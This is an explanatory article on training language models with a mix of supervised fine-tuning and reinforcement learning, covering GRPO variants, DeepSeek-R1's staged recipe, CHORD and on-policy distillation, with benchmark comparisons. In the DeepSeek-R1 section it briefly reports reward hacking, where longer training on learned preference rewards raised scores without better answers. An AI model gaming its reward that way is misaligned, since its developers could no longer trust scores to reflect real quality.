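# Combining supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning objectives for language models

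## The two training signals and why they are combined

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text (pretraining). They then train it on much less material to do particular things well. This later phase, post-training, relies mostly on two kinds of signal. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies finished solutions and raises the probability that the model gives to each token in them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own solutions, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually run SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Since 2025, researchers have also published a series of hybrid methods that use both signals in one training stage, mostly for mathematics problems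 whose answers a program can check.

Hybrid methods are easier to follow when both signals are written in the same notation, because the two signals' update formulas are nearly the same.

### Imitating a solution

Write $x$ for a problem, $y$ for a solution with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside it. The model's probability for a whole solution is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each one conditional on the problem and on the tokens before it:

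$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The text so far is a state, the next token is an action, and the model is a policy for choosing actions, which is why it is written as $\pi$.

A demonstration, $y^*$, is a complete solution from outside the current training run. A person may have written it, or a stronger model, or the same model in an earlier sampling run. SFT minimises the negative log-probability of the demonstration:

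$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

A token adds nothing to this loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and a lot if the probability was close to 0. Some implementations divide the sum by the number of tokens, which rescales the loss.

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.95 to three tokens in a correct demonstration of how to solve a problem. The first token might begin a step that the model would almost never take unprompted. The second might choose between two equally likely ways of writing the same thing, and the third might finish a routine sum.

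| Model's probability $p$ | Loss, $-\log p$ | Push on the token's raw score, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The last column shows the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own raw score, which is $1-p$. The SFT gradient on this score is therefore about twenty times larger for the surprising token than for the routine one, whether the surprise is the key idea of the solution or a quirk of the writer's style.

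### Rewarding the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning on mathematics needs a verifier to assign a reward to each rollout, which is a solution the model generates during training. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, in which the model must put its final answer in a marked box and a program extracts it and compares it with the known answer. The reward is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning.

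The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same problem several times and uses the average reward as the estimate.

One step on one problem goes as follows. A copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes a group of $G$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_G$. The verifier returns rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Each rollout then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group:

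$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token of rollout $i$ carries the same advantage $A_i$. The trainer then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \Big( \min\big( r_{i,t} A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i \big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}} \Big)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of the rollout in tokens and $r_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio:

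$$r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so trainers often make more than one update from each batch. The ratio corrects for the difference between the model being updated and the copy that generated the rollouts. The two are identical at the first update, so the ratio starts at 1. If a token's probability then rises from 0.50 to 0.55, its ratio becomes 1.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping stops the objective from pushing up the probability of a token in a successful rollout once its ratio passes 1.2, or pushing down the probability of a token in a failed one once its ratio drops below 0.8. The last term, $D_{\text{KL}}$, penalises drift away from a fixed reference model, with strength $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. Yan and colleagues set it to zero, as many recent recipes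 do.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant that removes two divisions from these formulas, one by response length and one by the standard deviation. Dividing by length gives each token of a long wrong answer a smaller penalty than each token of a short one, which encourages longer wrong answers. In a comparison on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Dr. GRPO kept response length from growing uncontrollably and made incorrect responses substantially shorter. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the rewards and penalties when successes are rare, because the standard deviation is then small. If one rollout in a group of eight is correct, the mean is 0.125, so the plain differences are +0.875 for the success and −0.125 for each failure. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.33, turns them into +2.65 and −0.38. *Concise Reasoning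 via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates the same factor of about three for a group of eight, and a factor of up to about ten for groups of 64 to 128.

Yan and colleagues drop both divisions in all their experiments. This leaves $A_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}$, which is also easier to calculate, so the example of the three tokens and the group of eight uses it.

### The same update with a different weight

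Differentiate either formula and the result is a sum of gradients of token log-probabilities, each multiplied by a number:

$$\sum_t w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that moves the model's parameters to make a token more likely. The token weight $w_t$ sets how far to move, and a negative weight reverses the direction. For SFT, the text is the demonstration and every weight is 1. For GRPO, the text is the model's own rollouts and the weight is $c_{i,t}\, r_{i,t} A_i$, where $A_i$ is the advantage and $c_{i,t}$ is 0 where clipping removes the token's gradient and 1 elsewhere. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives this form for Dr. GRPO. At the first update on a batch, the weight is just $A_i$.

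This view dates back to *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO. It has a table that lists SFT, PPO, GRPO and related methods by data source and "gradient coefficient", with a coefficient of 1 for SFT. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, similarly describe SFT as "implicitly treating its advantage as 1". Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, go further and derive the SFT and RL updates from a single objective.

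The two updates therefore differ in whose text they use and in how they weight it. Text is on-policy when the current model wrote it, and off-policy when it came from anywhere else, such as a person, a stronger model, or an old version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from the older contrast between online and offline learning, which concerns whether new data keeps arriving during training. Strictly speaking, GRPO's second update on a batch is already slightly off-policy, but Yan and colleagues still call it on-policy because the copy of the model that wrote the text is so recent.

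*DeepSeekMath* reports an experiment on whether it matters which model wrote the training text, provided the text is correct. The experiment started from a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT, and fine-tuned it on correct solutions only. In one run, the starting model had generated all the solutions in advance. In the other, the current model generated them throughout training. The two runs scored about the same on two benchmarks early on, but the run with fresh samples later scored clearly higher. This makes sense, since the starting model is a good stand-in for the current one only at the beginning. GRPO did better still, which may be because its weights also make wrong solutions less likely. However, the GRPO run also differed in taking its rewards from a learned reward model, whereas the other two used a rule to check answers.

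### What each signal lacks

If all eight rollouts in the earlier single-problem example are wrong, the rewards are all 0, their mean is 0, and every advantage is 0. The trainer has generated eight long solutions, but the reward provides no training signal. The same thing happens when all eight are right.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact relation. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the plain form of the update at the first step on a batch is

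$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,\big(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}\big)$$

where $\bar{s}_{+}$ and $\bar{s}_{-}$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and the incorrect rollouts. In a group of eight the factor in front is 0.25 with four successes, 0.11 with one, and 0 with none. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of a group with no signal is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With $G = 8$ that comes to under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, 66% for one it solves 5% of the time, and 92% for one it solves 1% of the time.

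How often this happens depends on the problems. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. With groups of 64, 17% still would give none. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyses a real GRPO run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight, in which 58.77% of training steps produced a group with identical rewards. That share grew during training.

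Such totals overstate the case for demonstrations because they include groups where every attempt succeeded. In Big-Math, the model always solved 7.2% of the problems and never solved 4.0%. Groups where every attempt succeeds waste computation, but the model has little left to learn from those problems, so demonstrations can help only with the failures. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with almost no correct rollouts the "dead zone". Many problems in its deliberately hard set fall there, and after ordinary GRPO training the model solved only about 35% of the set at least once in 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the share of problems on which every rollout failed correlated strongly with worse performance across checkpoints (r = −0.86). This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a worse model will fail whole groups more often whatever the cause of its weakness.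 More directly, Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on an easy and a hard set of problems, and found that it learned on the easy set but its rewards collapsed to zero on the hard one.

Even when some rollouts succeed, reinforcement learning has a second weakness, which is coarse credit assignment. The verifier returns one number for a solution that can run to thousands of tokens, and GRPO gives every token the same resulting advantage. If a rollout makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake as much as the correction. Huang and colleagues link this to side effects such as switching languages mid-solution.

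SFT has neither problem, because the demonstration gives a signal on every token, no matter how badly the model is doing. In the example, the token with probability 0.01 gets its push of 0.99 even though all eight rollouts failed. Rollouts alone would rarely have contained that token.

But SFT doesn't take into account whether the model's own attempts succeed. If the model already solves the problem eight times out of eight by a shorter route, the weight on the demonstration's tokens is still 1, and training still moves the model towards the demonstration's wording. SFT also never directly lowers the probability of a wrong answer. And the model is trained only to continue text that somebody else wrote, so when it makes a mistake in the third line of its own answer, it has to continue from text unlike any in the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues argue that on-policy training, by contrast,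 improves the model's behaviour in the situations its own outputs lead to.

So the two signals are strong in different places, and that is the whole motivation for combining them. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, who are critical of the hybrids, still call the motivation "intuitive". Huang and colleagues write the general form of a hybrid update by splitting the tokens in a group of $N$ solutions into those that the model generated and those that came from a demonstration:

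$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{own}} \alpha_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}) + \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{demo}} \beta_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are token weights (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the drift penalty in GRPO). The formula does not specify which problems get a demonstration, how much of the demonstration the model sees, or what weight to give a token such as the one at 0.01.

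### The shared test bed

Much of the published evidence comes from one experimental setup, which Yan and colleagues built for their method LUFFY. Limozin and colleagues list four other hybrid methods that use the same training set and base model: ReLIFT, SRFT, Prefix-RFT (Huang and colleagues) and HPT (Lv and colleagues).

The base model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters that Alibaba's Qwen team pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics. The problems come from OpenR1-Math-220k, a public collection with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Yan and colleagues started from a subset of 94,000 problems and removed solutions that were longer than 8,192 tokens or that the verifier marked wrong. About 46,000 problems remained, each with a DeepSeek-R1 solution as its demonstration. Every demonstration therefore earns a reward of 1, and the set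 excludes problems that DeepSeek-R1 could not solve within the length limit. The reinforcement learning runs use eight rollouts per problem.

The researchers measure the result on six mathematics benchmarks. AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC consist of American competition problems. MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench are larger and range from school level to olympiad problems and university science. Because the first three are small, the researchers average scores over 32 attempts at each problem; on the others they score a single attempt. Three further benchmarks test whether training on mathematics helps or hurts performance on other tasks: ARC-Challenge (school science), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (academic and professional exam questions). The HPT paper omits MMLU-Pro.

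Before this training, the base model averages 19.0 on the mathematics benchmarks and 15.4 on the general ones in Yan and colleagues' evaluation. The second average is somewhat suspect because the model's scores of 18.2 on ARC-Challenge and 11.1 on GPQA-Diamond are below what guessing among four options would give, and Lv and colleagues measured 30.9 and 28.3 for the same model on the same tests. Part of the large apparent gain in general reasoning probably comes from the model learning to state its answer in a form that the grading program recognises, so comparisons between trained models are safer than comparisons with the base.

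These are small research models, and their scores are far below those of current leading systems. The five hybrids' reported scores on AIME 2025 are between 21% and 27%. The setup is useful for comparing training methods under equal conditions, but Limozin and colleagues later found that many of the published comparisons had used weakened SFT baselines.

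## Training in stages: supervised first, then reinforcement learning

The simplest way to combine the two signals is to use them one at a time, training first on demonstrations and then on the model's own rollouts. The developer has to choose the demonstrations and decide when to switch and whether to switch back.

### DeepSeek-R1's four stages

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the best-known staged recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The recipe grew out of an experiment without SFT, in which DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its 671-billion-parameter pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and rewarded correct answers in the right format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions, which the rewards did not cover.

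DeepSeek then built R1 in four stages, using R1-Zero's solutions as raw material:

1. Cold-start SFT. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero for thousands of problems and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more on that pattern, and people checked the results. Training on this set gives the next stage a model that already reasons readably.
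2. First reinforcement learning stage. This is GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem, plus a reward for the share of words in the right language. It supplies a model that solves many more problems, and so can produce new demonstrations.
3. Second SFT stage. DeepSeek sampled several solutions per problem from that model and kept only the correct ones (rejection sampling), about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and software work, which brought in abilities that the verifier could not reward.
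4. Final reinforcement learning stage. This mixed checkable problems with general requests, which learned reward models scored. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking, where the score rises without the answers getting better.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Cold-start SFT | First RL | Second SFT | Final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
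| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The model after the cold start scores 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME and 25 points above it on IF-Eval. DeepSeek attributes the lower AIME score to the small size of the cold-start set. Later stages made up the difference on AIME, but the finished model is still 9 points behind R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese olympiad. The cold start therefore serves a purpose other than improving mathematics, and DeepSeek calls the motivation "primarily product-driven". The table covers a single pipeline in which data, rewards and amount of training all changed between stages,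 so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one stage.

Most of R1's reasoning demonstrations come from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning runs. They were selected by rejection sampling, which gives correct solutions a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0. Like GRPO, this reinforces correct solutions, but it doesn't penalize wrong ones, and it trains on stored text. DeepSeek uses it mainly to train the next model on solutions from an earlier run, together with other data.

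In the first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek set the clipping constant $\varepsilon$ to 10, an unusual choice that matters for rare tokens. With the more common 0.2, a token in a successful rollout that starts at a probability of 0.01 stops being reinforced once it reaches 0.012, whereas with 10 it can reach 0.11 within the same batch. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a low value removes the gradient from many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

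### When to stop imitating

In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, which introduced the hybrid method CHORD, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tracked a model's accuracy through an SFT stage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had its own concise answering style, on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell over the first few epochs (passes through the demonstrations), then rose above its starting level, then slipped a little. They call this pattern "shift-readapt-overfit".

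Their explanation is that the demonstrations first disrupt the model's existing way of solving problems, before it has learned DeepSeek-R1's. The disruption is worse because the demonstrations differ from the text the model itself writes. With more training, the model's text becomes more like the demonstrations and accuracy recovers. Eventually the model overfits to a limited set of solutions and its outputs become less varied, which leaves fewer different solutions for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

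Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO from two SFT checkpoints. The light one had trained for one epoch, and the thorough one was the best they found across different learning rates and numbers of epochs. For mathematics, they used 5,000 demonstrations and 20,000 reinforcement learning problems. They repeated the comparison on tool use, where a model has to call the right function with the right arguments. For that, they used the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 500 demonstrations and 5,000 problems.

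| Start of reinforcement learning | AMC before RL | AMC after RL | Tool use before RL | Tool use after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no SFT | 43.8 | 52.1 | 46.2 | 77.1 |
| Light SFT | 42.5 | 52.5 | 34.0 | 77.2 |
| Thorough SFT | 55.9 | 58.4 | 69.8 | 76.1 |

Thorough SFT scored higher on mathematics, including by about five points on each of the two AIME sets. Zhang and colleagues picked the thorough checkpoint by its score on the test set, which somewhat inflates its results. On tool use, light SFT finished one point ahead, which is too small a gap to prove much. But the light checkpoint had started reinforcement learning 36 points behind. Skipping SFT altogether worked just as well.

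Response lengths help explain the mathematics result. The original model's solutions averaged 659 tokens and the demonstrations 6,132. After light SFT, the model's average rose to 9,966, longer than the demonstrations, perhaps because it had learned to keep reconsidering but not when to stop. Reinforcement learning then cut the average to 1,322, close to the 1,423 of the model that had no SFT. Reinforcement learning seems to have undone most of the imitation, and the two models' AMC scores are almost the same. With thorough SFT, the average after reinforcement learning was still 4,830 tokens, so more of DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning style survived.

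The source of the demonstrations also matters. Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker model whose style is closer to the Llama model's, and the tool-use score after thorough SFT followed by reinforcement learning rose from 76.1 to 77.7.

### Predicting the final model from the SFT score

At many companies, separate teams run the two stages, and the SFT team tries to get the best benchmark score. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether maximizing the score after SFT produces the best final model. The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics with SFT and then GRPO, using more than a million GPU hours.

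In one setting, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning. Across runs with different numbers of examples and epochs, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.75 for Llama and 0.78 for Mistral-NeMo-12B, so a better SFT score usually went with a better final model. But maximizing the SFT score doesn't always produce the best final model. Mistral's SFT score kept rising through four epochs on the same data, while its final score stopped improving after two. With Qwen3-4B, extra epochs raised the SFT score substantially but lowered the final one.

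Training on the shortest solutions had a similar effect. These solutions are close to what the model would write anyway, so the SFT score rises quickly, but the model then gains less from reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which the stylistically closer teacher succeeded. The tasks may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues argue that mathematics benefits from long, detailed reasoning and tool use from short answers, so a familiar style may do little harm in tool use but much more in hard mathematics.

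Kang and colleagues found two better predictors of the final score. One is the loss on demonstrations held out of training, which starts to rise when the model overfits, even while its benchmark score is still going up. The other is pass@64, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. In the same experiments, held-out loss had a rank correlation with the final score of 0.94 for Llama and 0.90 for Mistral, while pass@64 had correlations of 0.95 and 0.92.

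It makes sense that pass@64 works, because GRPO gets a signal only from groups of rollouts that contain both successes and failures. Suppose one checkpoint solves half the problems every time and the other half never. Its average score is 50%, but none of its groups give a signal. Another checkpoint solves each problem 45% of the time. Its average score is lower, but about 99% of its groups of eight give a signal, and its pass@64 is practically 100%, compared with 50% for the first checkpoint.

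Held-out loss is only comparable between runs on the same kind of data, since some datasets are easier to predict than others. Pass@64 also works across datasets, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98, but it requires many attempts per problem (Kang and colleagues used 256). They excluded Qwen3 from these correlations because its versions all performed similarly after reinforcement learning.

### The reverse order

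Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, compared both orders on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.0 |
| SFT only | 47.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 49.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 52.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT | 37.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT with a penalty on drift | 38.3 |

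SFT after reinforcement learning erased most of the earlier gain. Fu and colleagues explain this through entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Reinforcement learning leaves entropy low, but when SFT on outside solutions begins, entropy jumps and accuracy drops sharply. Entropy then falls again but levels off after about 90 steps, which they interpret as a reduced capacity to learn.

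The 52.5 may be too low, given the weakened SFT baselines that Limozin and colleagues found, but an error there would hardly account for a 15-point gap. SFT after reinforcement learning does not always do harm. R1's second SFT stage came after reinforcement learning, and the AIME score rose from 74.0 to 78.1. Its reasoning demonstrations were correct solutions from the reinforcement learning checkpoint, so imitating them passed on what the model had learned in that run.

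Fu and colleagues also found a sign that SFT can change a model too much when it comes before reinforcement learning. They tracked each model's position in a space of output probabilities during training. SFT moved the model far from the base model, and reinforcement learning then moved it partly back while the score improved.

### Specialists and on-policy distillation

By 2026, several laboratories had extended the staged recipe by training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, tool use and other areas, then merging them into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training each specialist with fine-tuning and then GRPO, a pipeline adapted from the one used for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2.

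One way to merge specialist models is to sample solutions from all of them and fine-tune one model on the collection, which repeats R1's second SFT stage on a larger scale. Another is to run reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did. DeepSeek-V4 replaced this mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with on-policy distillation.

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes its own solution to a problem. The specialist for that kind of problem (the teacher) reads the solution and computes the probability that it would have given to each token. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, turns the comparison into an advantage for each token:

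$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigns it 0.9, the advantage is +0.59 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead assigns it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero.

| Method | Who writes the text | Token weight |
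|---|---|---|
| SFT | Somebody else | 1 for every token |
| GRPO | The model being trained | One advantage for the whole rollout |
| On-policy distillation | The model being trained | A separate advantage for each token |

Distillation on the student's own rollouts differs from imitating demonstrations, even when the same teacher could have written them. If the student makes a mistake in the third line, the teacher's probabilities for the fourth line show how the teacher would continue from that mistake, which demonstrations seldom do. Distillation can also lower a token's probability, and its weight shrinks to zero as the student comes to match the teacher, whereas the SFT weight stays at 1. However, distillation needs a teacher model that runs during training and supplies probabilities, so a human-written solution can't score a rollout, though it can serve as a demonstration.

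Distillation is weaker than SFT on tokens that the student almost never writes. A token with a probability of 0.01 turns up in about one rollout in a hundred, and the formula above only covers tokens that turn up. DeepSeek-V4 therefore compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every position, which also makes the gradient less noisy. It minimises the reverse KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions that weights each token by the student's probability:

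$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

Even so, the push on a token the student rarely produces is small. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the student gives the better one a probability of 0.01 where the teacher gives it 0.9. Under the reverse KL divergence, the push on that token's raw score is 0.07, against 0.99 if the token came from a demonstration. The forward KL divergence, which weights by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's, gives 0.89. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering tasks, uses the forward version with four teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues for the reverse version because it concentrates the student on continuations to which the teacher gives high probability.

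The problem is less serious if the student and teacher are already similar. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) start the student and all the teachers from the same SFT checkpoint, which they found critical for stable training. The supervised stage therefore still matters, because it enables the student to produce useful behaviour before the teachers begin to score its outputs.

Ma and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of merging methods, on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. They scored each method on a scale from 0 (the SFT checkpoint) to 1 (the specialists) and averaged the scores over mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. On-policy distillation reached 0.94, mixed reinforcement learning 0.88 and SFT on the specialists' solutions 0.82. SFT slightly beat the specialist on instruction following but closed only 65% of the gap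 between the checkpoint and the specialist in software engineering, where tasks take many steps and early mistakes affect all later ones.

Most of these researchers work at Xiaomi, which uses the method in its own models. The lead of 0.06 on a handful of benchmarks is modest. Distillation also needed far fewer samples than mixed reinforcement learning, about 30,000 compared with 150,000 or more in software engineering, but that count excludes the training of the specialists.

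The results for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, are mostly similar. Distillation raised its AIME 2025 score from 89.3 to 94.1, slightly above the best teacher's 93.9. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 67.8 to 73.4, slightly below the teacher's 74.2. Distillation worked less well on BrowseComp, a web research test, where the student's score rose from 42.5 to 45.4, compared with the teacher's 51.7. A creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

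The method spread quickly during 2026. DeepSeek-V4 merged more than ten teachers, and Solar Open 2 merged twelve into a model with 250 billion parameters. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 includes a frozen copy of the student among the teachers to limit drift on problems where the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar behavior.

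The recipes differ on whether the student is also trained with a reward. Solar Open 2 trains the student only to match the teacher, so the update doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. By default, MiMo-V2-Flash adds the ordinary GRPO advantage, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, to the teacher's score for each token. A rollout to which the teacher assigns low probability can then still be reinforced if it reaches the right answer.

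## Adding the two losses: CHORD

Staged training applies only one of the two losses at a time. The alternative is to train on their sum, so that every update draws on both demonstrations and rollouts. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give each loss.

Adding the two losses predates today's reasoning models. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, first trained their model on human translations. They then refined it on the sum of a reward for the model's own translations, based on their overlap with a human one, and 0.017 times the log-probability of the human translation. This raised the automatic score for English to French by about a point, but human raters saw no improvement. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, gave the reward loss a weight of 0.9984 and the imitation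 loss a weight of 0.0016. Training on the reward alone produced a higher automatic score, but people found the resulting summaries much harder to read than those from the model trained on both losses.

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, used a related loss term for a different purpose. Reinforcement learning on human preferences had lowered the model's scores on standard language benchmarks, so OpenAI added a loss on ordinary pretraining text, with a coefficient of 27.8. That text contains no demonstrations of the task, and training on it protects abilities the model already has.

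These weights range from 0.0016 to 27.8. A weight is hard to interpret by itself because the two losses can produce gradients of very different sizes.

### One coefficient and its schedule

CHORD, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains on

$$L(\theta) = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

where the mixing coefficient $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1. Each loss is an average over the tokens in its own batch. In the mathematics experiments, a step uses 64 demonstrations and 32 other problems with eight rollouts each. The demonstrations and the reinforcement learning problems come from separate sets, so no problem needs both.

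The combined loss gives every demonstration token a weight of $\mu$, instead of the 1 it has in SFT, and multiplies the GRPO weights by $1-\mu$. With $\mu = 0.1$, the push on the raw score of the earlier example's token with probability 0.01 falls from 0.99 to 0.099.

Staged training is a special case of this loss, in which $\mu$ is 1 for a number of steps and 0 afterwards. Methods that alternate between SFT and reinforcement learning switch $\mu$ between 1 and 0 repeatedly. The equivalence covers only the loss, since a developer who trains in stages can also change the learning rate and batch size from one stage to the next.

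Zhang and colleagues lowered $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, then held it there. At 64 demonstrations per step, the model trains on 12,800 demonstrations while $\mu$ is falling, or about two and a half passes through the set of 5,000. This is about as much imitation as in a short SFT stage, but here reinforcement learning gradually takes over during the imitation. For tool use, where training lasted 100 steps, $\mu$ reached its final value after 30 steps.

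They compared this schedule with several fixed values of $\mu$ by tracking the reward during training. All the fixed values gave lower rewards than the schedule. Values of 0.1 and 0.5 hurt the reward, and 0.02 gave about the same reward as training without demonstrations. Their explanation is that a fixed $\mu$ keeps training the model toward two incompatible styles, its own short one and DeepSeek-R1's long one, so it never settles into either.

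They also tried setting $\mu$ from the model's results, as $\mu = \max(0, \tau - \bar{R})$, where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the current rollouts and $\tau$ is a threshold. Imitation then fades as the model improves and stops once the average reward reaches $\tau$. On tool use, a threshold of 0.5 gave a score of 78.1, slightly above the 77.6 of the fixed timetable. A threshold of 0.7 gave 75.6, below the 77.1 of reinforcement learning alone. With this rule, the developer has to tune the threshold instead of choosing a timetable.

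### Why the plain sum usually fails

The simplest summed loss gives both terms the same fixed weight. Two research groups used it as a baseline and found it worse than reinforcement learning alone. Huang and colleagues tested it on the shared test bed, averaging over six mathematics benchmarks. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, tested it on three other models and five benchmarks.

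| Comparison | SFT alone | RL alone | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.1 | 45.5 | 40.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 | 32.2 | 29.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.3 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6 | 42.9 | 40.1 |

For Chen and colleagues, the sum landed between its two ingredients each time. For Huang and colleagues, it came out below both.

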